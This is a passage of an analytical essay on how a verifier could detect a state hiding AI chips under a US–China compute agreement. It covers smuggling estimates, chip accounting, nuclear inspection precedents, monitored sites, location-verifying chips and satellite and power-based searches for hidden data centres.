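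CSET's figure looks lower. Tavenner cites an unnamed estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most of the difference is probably a matter of units, as a comparison of the main estimates for those two years suggests:

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024 plus ChinaTalk for 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

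CSET's number fits Epoch AI's count of chips. It also fits ChinaTalk's total, if somebody read H100-equivalents as chips. Epoch AI's two figures differ because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. ChinaTalk assumed more of the older models. The estimates are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its own market estimate.

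A few large cases make up most of the evidence. Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. A single discovery could cause a similar jump in a verifier's estimate of undeclared chips.

Customs records can reveal large flows without any informant. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Purchasing records can reveal much smaller amounts.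 C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and other data to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought within about half a year.

A secret state project might leave fewer traces. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and customs officers have little reason to hide their arrival. A government deceiving a verifier could keep the chips off the market and alter its own customs figures.

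The Chinese state may already have been involved. On 21 November 2026 the New York Times, citing current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, reported that China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, had run a campaign to get around Western export controls for at least two years. According to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), which summarises the report, a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) notes that Chen has repeatedly called resisting Western technology restrictions an important duty of his agency. If the report is right, some chips may have entered China through channels that neither prosecutors nor market surveys cover well, and Epoch AI's detection rate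 of a quarter may be too high for them.

An agreement would help the verifier because both governments would open records they now keep from each other. But a careful verifier would still assume it detects a smaller share of state-run diversion than journalists have of commercial smuggling.

### What a 5 percent error could hide

Suppose a state has 5 million H100-equivalents and the verifier knows the total to within 5 percent. The verifier could miss up to 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than many secret projects would need. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days.

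The verifier also has to decide how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. Suppose "within 5 percent" means that the estimate is off by less than 250,000 chips in 95 cases out of 100, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. If the verifier raises the alarm at any shortfall above 250,000, it will wrongly accuse an honest state about once in 40 counts. But it will catch a state that has hidden 250,000 chips only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the apparent shortfall as to enlarge it. The chance of detection reaches 95 percent only when the state has hidden about 460,000 chips. A lower alarm level would catch smaller diversions but produce more false accusations.

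On these assumptions, chip accounting would probably reveal the half million hidden chips in *Plan A*'s cheating scenario, but it would not help enforce MIRI's limit of 16. It would also work only for chips that had left some record, because the verifier's estimate would not include any others.

Public estimates have errors much larger than 5 percent. ChinaTalk gives ranges for legal imports, smuggling and domestic production. If half the width of each range is treated as an independent error, the combined error (the square root of the sum of the squares) is about 640,000 on a stock of 1.8 million, or 35 percent. If the amount of smuggling were known exactly, the error would fall to about 280,000. The calculation treats the ranges as symmetrical, which understates how large the smuggled stock might be.

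The same percentage error also amounts to more chips as the stock grows. If American companies hold even half of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, a Chinese verifier with a 5 percent error could be off by 500,000. If the American stock tripled, the same percentage error would be 1.5 million.

The term for scrap and failures becomes more important once growth stops. ChinaTalk ignores failed chips. This matters little while the stock more than triples every year, because less than a tenth of it is over two years old. During a long pause, the whole stock would age. Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. If between 5 and 10 percent of 5 million chips failed in a year, between 250,000 and 500,000 chips would be dead. One year of unverified failures would add as much uncertainty as the original 5 percent error. The simplest remedy is for the state to hand over each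 dead chip so that inspectors can check it and watch it being destroyed.

### South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have twice had to reconstruct what a state had produced before they arrived. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to judge whether the government had declared all its highly enriched uranium. The weapons material had come from a single pilot plant, which closed in 1990. Inspectors went through the plant's operating records, worked out how much uranium-235 had gone in, and compared that with the amount that had come out in product and waste.

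At first the figures did not balance. The inspectors spent many more months on the records with help from the plant's staff, and the government let them visit places it had not declared. In 1993 the agency concluded that, given the uncertainties in such data, the plant could have produced about what South Africa had declared. The government had destroyed many documents about the weapons, but the plant's production records survived.

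Chip factories also keep detailed records, and their software tracks each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps. An AI verifier could attempt a similar reconstruction if the state cooperated. This would take longer than it did in South Africa, which had one small plant that had already closed, because China has several chip manufacturers that are still expanding. Even in South Africa, the inspectors could say only that the declaration was consistent with the records.

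North Korea did not cooperate in the same way. In its first declaration, in May 1992, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plutonium, the waste and the surfaces of equipment at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. One form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over about three years. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, so there had to be more of both somewhere else.

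The inspectors had proved the declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea had put the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty.

Chips have no such clock, and a missing chip leaves no dust. But verifiers can still check one record against another that the state doesn't control, as inspectors did in North Korea. If a foreign company delivered memory for a million chips and the state declared 700,000 chips, inspectors would have a similar mismatch to explain. They might also find it just as hard to tell how many finished chips were missing, since spare memory can sit in a warehouse.

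### What would narrow the error

Chips are much easier to account for than uranium because they are separate objects that inspectors can number and count. Nuclear plants handle much of their material as gas, liquid or powder, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, with some error each time. If inspectors recorded every chip as it left the packaging plant and followed each later sale, their error for new chips would be the number missing from the register, rather than a percentage of the total.

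Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how company employees used to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. The method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to extend to millions of chips. But governments relying on an agreement might pay for permanent inspectors at the few plants that package AI chips.

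Inspectors could then check that registered chips were still where they should be. In the study that Tavenner discusses, CSET's researchers compared physical inspections with several remote methods. Only physical inspections and one remote method met all their criteria. In that method, trusted servers exchange signals with a chip and use the travel time to estimate how far away it is. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. However, current versions of it identify each chip by a secret key stored on the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access might extract the key. They propose instead recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which correctly identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

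Requiring export licences would improve sales records. American rules have required a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil since 16 November 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials can compare the buyer and quantity named in each application with customs data, though a front company can supply false information.

None of this would help much with chips made before registration began. At the recent growth rate, chips that exist today would make up only about 9 percent of the stock in two years. But if an agreement stopped or slowed production, the unregistered chips would remain a large part of the stock until they wore out, which is a strong reason to start the register years before any agreement takes effect. Even then, the register would not include chips from a factory the verifier didn't know about, or the several hundred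 thousand that smugglers have probably already brought into China. Registered chips could also disappear while the state was moving them to monitored sites.

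## Watch the state gather its chips into monitored sites

Chip accounting gives the verifier only a rough estimate of how many chips to expect, and the error could hide a large project. Under most proposals, the state would therefore also gather its AI chips into a limited number of monitored sites. This step, called centralisation, simplifies the verifier's job. Once the law forbids keeping many chips anywhere else, inspectors who find thousands of them in an ordinary warehouse have found a violation and don't need to work out what the chips were computing.

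### How the collection would work

No government has ever gathered its AI chips into monitored sites. Doing so would start with a law requiring owners to register their chips. National authorities would then either move the chips to an approved site or convert the building that already houses them into one. Foreign inspectors would count the chips at each site, seal doors and equipment, install cameras, and return periodically to recount them. Inspections like these would require the state to let foreigners into its data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin them immediately because they need no new technology.

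MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives the job of finding chips to member countries' intelligence services and police. They would work from supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and could use challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the state has not declared. The treaty would come into force in stages. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, and would visit less often once engineers had built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

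Plan A calls the monitored sites "whitesites". According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They would then locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to whitesites, which the other side's auditors could enter.

A state would have to move relatively few chips. Rodriguez and Cox cite Plan A's estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres, which a state could declare without moving the chips. If that share holds for the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China, about 18,000 are elsewhere, such as in universities and small companies.

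MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt small laboratories, but about 31,000 owners at that limit would together legally hold half a million. A state could build a large stock by quietly buying from them, so the register should also include these small holdings, and inspectors should visit some of the owners at random.

Reading serial numbers is not enough for the count, because a state could fill racks with broken or imitation chips and keep the real ones. Inspectors would have to pick chips at random and make each one complete a calculation that only a working chip of the declared type could finish in time. Nuclear inspectors use a formula to decide how many items to test:

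sample size ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items at the site, d is the number of fakes the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 1,000 fakes. With only 100 fakes, the inspectors would have to test about 3,000 chips for the same chance. Either number looks manageable, so the count on arrival could be quite reliable, though it tests only the chips that arrive.

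### Why track chips and not buildings

A verifier could instead concentrate on finding data centres, which are large and stay in one place. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips and their supply chain, for several reasons. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model over a network, so a state could divide a project among many modest buildings. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that might take part in such a project. Secret data centres may also be hard to detect. Chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity the treaty limits, and their supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

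The argument is persuasive for new chips, which inspectors can register at the factory, but weaker for chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips at some initial moment, either at the factory or through self-reporting and inspections, and then monitoring them. For chips already in use, only self-reporting and inspections remain, and a cheating state would falsify its report. If a chip is on no list, the verifier must again search for the building it is in.

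### When the government is hiding the chips

Suppose a Chinese company hides 5,000 chips from an honest Chinese government. Tax officials can compare the company's purchases with its registration, the grid operator can report an unexplained load, and the police can search the building. An employee who knows about the chips can report them and perhaps collect a reward. The company cannot alter the customs files or arrest the employee.

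Suppose the ministry running the collection withholds some of the chips. It compiles the register, and the officials who would check the register work for the same government. So do the police who guard the warehouse where the withheld chips are stored, and the authorities to whom an employee might report the crime. Foreign inspectors see only the chips the ministry brings them, with matching paperwork. Centralisation even helps such a government, because it gives officials a legal reason to take possession of private chips and move them in bulk.

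A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out Plan A, expected the Chinese and American governments to be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could. Scher and Thiergart also treat a well-resourced state as the main threat. Several methods in MIRI's draft, above all compulsory reports and domestic police work, lose most of their value against such a state. The methods that remain useful depend on somebody the state doesn't control, such as a foreign seller or another country's intelligence service.

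The same problem arises if the United States is the inspected state. Private companies own most American AI chips, keep their own records, and might object to taking part in a fraud. A Chinese verifier would probably worry more about chips that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had bought, since both already run computers at secret sites.

A simple protection is for owners to send their registrations to the foreign verifier and their own government at the same time. An official who wanted to hide a thousand of a company's chips would then need the company's help. This doesn't cover chips the government bought itself, and a company under enough pressure would help the government hide its chips.

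### Before the agreement

A state can hide chips most easily before anybody is counting them. Arms control talks usually last months or years, and both sides learn early what the treaty will require, which gives a state that plans to cheat time to prepare. That time is more useful when the stock of chips is growing fast. If the number of chips in the world more than triples every year, as it has recently, about 70 percent of the chips that exist on the day of signing are less than a year old. A state that starts a year before signing can set new chips aside before anyone installs them, so no data centre ever has a record of them.

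Chinese companies have placed very large chip orders in a short time. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that three of them ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, for over $16 billion. An H20 does arithmetic about 15 percent as fast as an H100, so the orders came to roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. IFP calculated that they would more than double China's stock of H20s. Outsiders could calculate this because the seller was American.

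An outside party can learn a good deal from records of this kind even when the buyer's government doesn't help. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), the C4ADS study that found restricted Nvidia chips at Chinese universities, also used trade data and company records to map shipments through Southeast Asia and analyse who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already examining.

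Two groups of chips would mostly stay hidden: foreign chips imported on false papers, perhaps with official help, and domestic chips for which the state or its companies wrote the only production records. The parties could shrink the first group by dating the opening accounts well before the talks began. The state would then have to present every chip that foreign companies had sold to its buyers during the negotiations, or explain where it went.

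### At registration

To register chips, a state must first decide which processors count as AI chips. American export controls already set such a threshold, but processors below it can be useful in bulk. Graphics cards for video games do much the same arithmetic, and a state might buy large numbers of them and adapt them. A member of MIRI's technical governance team thinks outsiders would be very likely to notice this.

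The verifier can test the register by taking customer lists from foreign sellers, choosing buyers at random and asking to see their chips. It can also look for large data centres that appear in company announcements but not in the register. Neither check catches a buyer who was a front for somebody else. If a company has closed, the government can tell the inspectors it doesn't know what happened to the chips, which may be true. An honest government would have cases like this too, so a handful of them proves little. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for example if most of the missing chips were recent models from a few dealers.

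### In transport

A server holding eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a large lorry can carry roughly a thousand chips. The roughly 18,000 chips that might have to move within China would fill fewer than twenty lorries. If inspectors count only at the destination, the state can blame a shortfall on theft or on a clerical error at the departure site. Inspectors therefore have to count the chips before they leave, seal the containers, and check the seals and count again on arrival. They would still miss any chips that officials had removed before the first count.

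The large data centres would stay where they are, but the state could secretly remove chips from them in the days between signing the agreement and the inspectors' arrival. It would then struggle to explain empty racks, loose cables, or a cooling system several times larger than the remaining machines need. Inspectors should go to the largest sites first, since these could lose the most chips, and compare what they find with purchase records and past electricity bills.

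### Seals and cameras

A seal is a tag or a loop of optical fibre that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. It lets an inspector tell whether someone has opened a door since the last visit, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Cameras record what happens between visits. Both work only as long as the state tolerates them. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The equipment still served its purpose, because other governments knew at once.

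Iran is the more worrying precedent. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, including some at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced and could not recover that information. If a state switched off the cameras at its chip sites for six months, inspectors could afterwards recount the registered chips and see whether any were missing. But if it switched off the cameras at its chip factories, inspectors would have no list of the chips made during the gap to check against.

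Servers in a working data centre are also hard to keep sealed. If 5 to 10 percent of chips fail each year, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips have to replace 14 to 27 a day, so they would constantly be breaking the seals. It would make more sense to seal the outer doors and the spare-parts store, and to search whatever people carry out.

Sealing is much easier if the chips are switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what running chips are doing aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites. David is a self-described non-expert, but Scher and Thiergart also judged in 2024 that most technical methods needed years of development. A shutdown would be very expensive, but it would let inspectors seal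 whole rooms for months, with a power meter outside to show whether anybody had turned the machines back on.

### Chips that report where they are

The signal-timing method that CSET's researchers favoured could help the verifier between visits. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time of the reply gives a limit:

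greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A reply that takes 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Slowing the reply only makes the chip look farther away, so delay alone can't make a chip in Beijing seem to be in Singapore.

CSET's researchers wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They rejected inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite or by the layout of the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that none of these were secure enough. He said signal timing also has serious limitations, and he saw inspections as a useful supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results.

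The study was meant to help American export officials catch smugglers, which mainly requires knowing what country a chip is in, while a treaty verifier would need to know which building. A timing error of one millisecond amounts to 100 kilometres, so a chip moved to a hidden site in the same city would probably still pass. With a trusted server inside each monitored site, the verifier could reduce the error to a microsecond, or 100 metres, but only if the chip's response time were equally steady.

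The bigger difficulty is that the state physically holds the chips and can spend years taking them apart in national laboratories. Scher and Thiergart, like Tee and Happel, worry that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could have another machine answer from the right place while the chip works somewhere else. They think new chips, or small processors added beside existing ones, could report a location, but that both would probably need better protection against tampering.

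If every chip has its own key, a state that wants to move 100,000 chips has to extract 100,000 keys, unless it finds a flaw shared by every chip of that model. That would make a large diversion much more laborious than a small one. Inspectors could also choose a registered chip at random, ask the state to show it, and check that it is the one responding. Signal timing looks useful between visits for deciding where to inspect next, but too weak to replace inspections. It can't reveal a chip that was never registered, or distinguish a chip that has failed from one that somebody has disconnected and taken away.

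### Scrap, failures and undeclared factories

When the state hands over a dead chip for destruction, inspectors have to match it to the register, because the state could hand over a dead chip from its undeclared stock and keep a declared one that still works. A good workshop might also be able to repair a dead chip, since the fault may be in its memory or circuit board while the processor is sound. Destroying the whole unit prevents this, but some usable parts are lost.

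Rejects from chip factories pose a similar problem. The processor in an H100 has 144 main computing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few faults can still become a good product. An outsider can't tell from a factory's records whether a die it wrote off was really useless. MIRI's team suggests putting cameras in the plants, having inspectors count parts at successive stages of production, and checking that workers dispose of defective parts properly. Inspectors stationed there permanently would see most of what happens.

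An undeclared factory would escape all these checks, but it would be very hard to build. MIRI's team notes that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML knows which customers have its most advanced chipmaking machines, so a verifier could account for each one. Chinese factories use an older type of machine, which suppliers sold in larger numbers over many years, so a verifier would be less sure of finding them all. Even so, unrecorded production at a declared plant seems more likely than a secret factory.

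*Introducing Plan A* describes the chip supply as easy to control, since all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries they strongly influence. That is plausible for factories in third countries if Washington and Beijing make the same demand. But factories in China would be under the authority of the state that the Americans are trying to check, so control there depends on how soon American auditors get inside and how freely they can move around.

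### How much could China divert?

In a supplement to the scenario about covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort beginning one year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, so if the remaining chance is split evenly, the team sees a one in ten chance that the true figure is above 1.4 percent.

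The estimate comes from the team's own modelling and assumes that Washington carries out the policies in Plan A competently. The percentage refers to the world's stock of chips at the start of the deal. The word "unambiguous" matters because American analysts might strongly suspect a diversion of this size and still be unable to prove it. The team based the estimate on how well it thinks chips can be traced. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

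The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The table converts the whole range, using the scenario's total of 200 million at the start of 2029. The last column assumes that China still has 9 percent of the world's chips on its territory, the share implied by recent figures from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI.

| | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents | Share of chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
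| Low end | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1% |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 8% |
| High end | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 16% |

*Introducing Plan A* concludes that Washington could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in whitesites. This seems to confuse a share of the world's chips with a share of China's. If China held 9 percent of the world's chips and diverted 1.4 percent of the world's chips, only about 84 percent of its own would be in whitesites.

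The median of 1.5 million is also three times the half million hidden chips in the scenario's cheating branch. On the earlier calculation, the larger number would cut the project's delay from about fourteen years to six. One of the scenario's authors has pointed out that the 1.5 million doesn't account for detection. The verifier would have years after the deal began to find some of these chips, so a project might not keep them all.

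The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. They say the estimate remains substantially uncertain and that more work could improve the analysis a good deal. Commercial smuggling suggests that the top of the range is not especially cautious. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But smugglers took several years to move that many and faced weaker controls than Plan A would impose.

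The MIRI team member who discussed graphics cards separately guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty. That is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the 20 million in the world at the end of 2025, about the same as Plan A's range. The agreement is weak evidence, since the team member also wrote that nobody knows the number.

The AI Futures Project's range covers only Chinese diversion. China would presumably want a similar estimate for the United States, where diverting the same share would involve far more chips. If the United States owned half of the 200 million and kept back 8 percent of its own, it would have 8 million H100-equivalents outside the monitored sites.

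## Search for hidden data centres from outside

To use chips it has hidden from the count, a state has to switch them on. A large group of running chips uses a lot of electricity and releases that energy as heat, and a verifier can look for both from a distance. How well this works depends mostly on whether the chips are in one place and how many ordinary buildings nearby look the same.

### What a large cluster gives off

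An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 MW. Power per chip is similar at Colossus, xAI's computer in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus has about 200,000 AI chips and needs about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

A training cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 140 MW uses as much power as about 117,000 households. A small town of 4,000 households draws only about 5 MW. A steelworks that makes two million tonnes a year is a closer match. It averages about 140 MW, because melting scrap in electric furnaces and rolling the steel takes very roughly 600 kWh per tonne. But its demand jumps with each batch of scrap, while a training cluster runs day and night at a fairly steady level. An aluminium smelter runs just as steadily, and a small one that makes 90,000 tonnes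 a year uses about as much power as the cluster.

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove continuously. Removing 140 MW by evaporation would take about 5,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. Many sites blow air over coils of coolant instead.

Most of a data centre's supporting equipment stands outdoors. A substation lowers the voltage of the incoming supply, and rows of diesel generators provide backup power. Chillers, which refrigerate the cooling liquid, and cooling towers, which release heat into the air, stand beside the computer halls or on the roof. The building work is also conspicuous. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas needs an area larger than 450 football pitches, and building it takes a few thousand workers and about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fibre-optic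 cables are a much weaker sign, because chips at a single site exchange most of their data with each other and any large office also has a cable to the outside.

Power use is also becoming a weaker sign of a hidden data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt has risen by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because owners have bought more efficient chips. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 58 MW with chips three years newer than the H100, and 32 MW with chips five years newer. If an agreement sets its threshold in H100-equivalents and chips keep getting more efficient, the smallest forbidden site will need less power every year.

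### How analysts find and size data centres now

Epoch AI launched a public map of the largest AI data centres, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, in November 2025. Its researchers use news, rumours and existing databases to decide where to look. For each site they study satellite pictures, building permits and other local documents, and count the cooling units and the fans on each unit. A model uses the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the units to estimate how much heat the site can remove. The researchers use this figure to estimate the site's power, and then use the power to estimate the number of chips.

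Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that chillers of this size are hard to hide and describes the resulting estimates as surprisingly narrow. However, the true cooling capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on fan speed, according to Epoch AI's own notes on the method, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A verifier can tolerate this error because a hidden 140 MW site would be a violation even if an analyst estimated it at 70 MW.

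Missing a site altogether would be worse. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide. That figure does not measure how much the method can detect, because Epoch AI had started with the United States and was still adding sites. But Epoch AI warned that some data centres would be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

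The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and follows two of them. One is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite pictures from May 2024 showed fenced construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August.

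The other site is xAI's Colossus. The cooling method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW for its power, and the published figure is 300 MW. Local permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Neither owner was trying to hide its site. Khazna had announced its project to the press, and the Memphis utility had published a satellite picture of Colossus labelled with two substations and their capacities. Epoch AI based its count of working chips at a second xAI site partly on Musk's social media posts. A secret project would provide none of this. The Federation of American Scientists also concludes that visible-light pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Today's maps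 are therefore much stronger evidence that outsiders can measure a known site than that they can find an unknown one.

### What a government could conceal

A verifier with its own satellites can at least photograph the state's whole territory. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost more than $140 million at the lowest price. A large government could afford that, and free pictures with less detail are enough to show where somebody has cleared land. At Ajman, free pictures with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the site the day before the announcement.

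A data centre is easiest to see during construction. A large one usually takes 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, and until the roof goes on, an analyst can sometimes work out from the foundations how many rows of equipment the building will hold. If a building attracts suspicion in 2031, analysts can still study archived pictures of its construction in 2028, which the state can't change.

A state that converts an existing factory avoids much of the visible construction. Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, but it was still easy to recognise because xAI had to add substations, turbines and long rows of cooling units outside. A former steelworks might already have enough power and cooling, in which case satellite pictures would show little change. Pictures also don't show the chips, and analysts can't use them to distinguish an AI cluster from a hall of ordinary servers.

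Infrared cameras detect heat, so covering the equipment would not be enough to hide it. The Ajman site is designed to use 100 MW on 100,000 square metres, or about 1,000 watts per square metre, which is roughly the strength of midday sun. That much heat ought to stand out at night. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects that heat from buildings and equipment would probably be visible at that resolution, but it did not test this and lists it as a subject for future research. Factories also give off heat, and an operator can release heat into a river instead of the air.

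Electricity records could be strong evidence if the state did not falsify them. National totals are too coarse to reveal a 140 MW data centre. China uses about 10 trillion kWh a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, so the site would account for about one part in 8,000, and power lines lose hundreds of times as much. Readings from individual substations would be far more useful, and a treaty could also require the state to hand over hourly figures for every customer above about 10 MW. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) treats it as settled that grid monitoring and satellite pictures can track the largest data centres, but the evidence it cites is Epoch AI's map, which shows sites whose owners built them openly. A government that controls the grid also controls the readings, and a site with its own power station may never appear in them.

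False readings would have to agree with what the verifier can see, such as the number of power lines running to a factory, and with the factory's output. If a smelter reports using 140 MW but ships no more aluminium than a plant half its size, the verifier has reason to ask where the rest of the power is going.

Purchases of transformers and cooling equipment leave records. Buyers order a transformer for a site this size many months ahead, from one of a limited number of makers. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so a Chinese verifier could learn something from foreign sellers. China makes its own, so an American verifier would have to ask Chinese companies, which answer to the government under suspicion. In both countries, factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres buy the same equipment. Purchase records would therefore be more useful for checking a suspect site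 than for finding one, and there seems to be no published test of either use.

### Innocent buildings that look the same

Many legal buildings have the same large flat roof, substation and rows of fans as a data centre. Warehouses can usually be recognised by their loading bays and lorries. Cold stores, battery plants and chip factories are harder to rule out, and a data centre that runs websites or banking systems may look identical to one that trains AI. The Federation of American Scientists notes that designs vary between companies and countries, and that a substation next to a suspicious hall may serve other users. It describes automated detection of data centres as mostly conceptual so far.

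A small error rate produces many false alarms when the search covers a whole country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 10,000 large industrial buildings and one of them houses a secret project. A search method that has a 90 percent chance of flagging that building, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, will produce about 200 false alarms. Any one flagged building then has less than a half percent chance of being the hidden site, and the verifier can't ask to visit every flagged building.

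Requiring a second method with the same error rates to flag a site as well would cut the false alarms to about four and lower the chance of catching the hidden site from 90 to 81 percent, if the two methods made mistakes independently. In practice their mistakes would often coincide. A battery plant that looks suspicious because of its cooling will also have a large substation, use a lot of power and glow in infrared. Signals from different kinds of activity are more useful, for example when a building uses as much power as a steelworks but hardly any lorries come and go.

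An agreement could reduce the number of buildings analysts need to investigate by requiring the state to declare every large data centre, including those without AI chips, and every industrial site that draws more than a certain amount of power. Analysts could then concentrate on buildings that were missing from the list or didn't match their description. This would take more paperwork but no new technology. A state that was hiding something would also have to make a false declaration and keep it consistent for years.

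### A data centre under a dam

Plan A includes a hard case for this kind of search, in which China puts a secret project under a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so the dam is a test of the plan.

Placing a data centre at a hydroelectric dam weakens several signals. The power station can supply the chips directly, so no electricity has to pass through the public grid. The river always provides cold water, and 140 MW of heat would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres of water a second by only about 0.03°C. The site already has substations, guards and heavy traffic. Rock overhead hides the halls from every kind of camera.

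The verifier could still check how much electricity the dam ought to produce:

power in kW = flow in m³ per second × drop in metres × 9.81 × efficiency

With the same river, a drop of 100 metres and turbines that are 90 percent efficient, the dam would generate about 880 MW. If the power lines carried only 740 MW away, something near the dam would be using the other 140 MW. Analysts can measure the drop quite well from pictures, but they would have to infer the flow from rainfall and water levels, and a 16 percent error in the flow would hide the whole 140 MW. The operator may also let water past the turbines for ordinary reasons, such as flood control.

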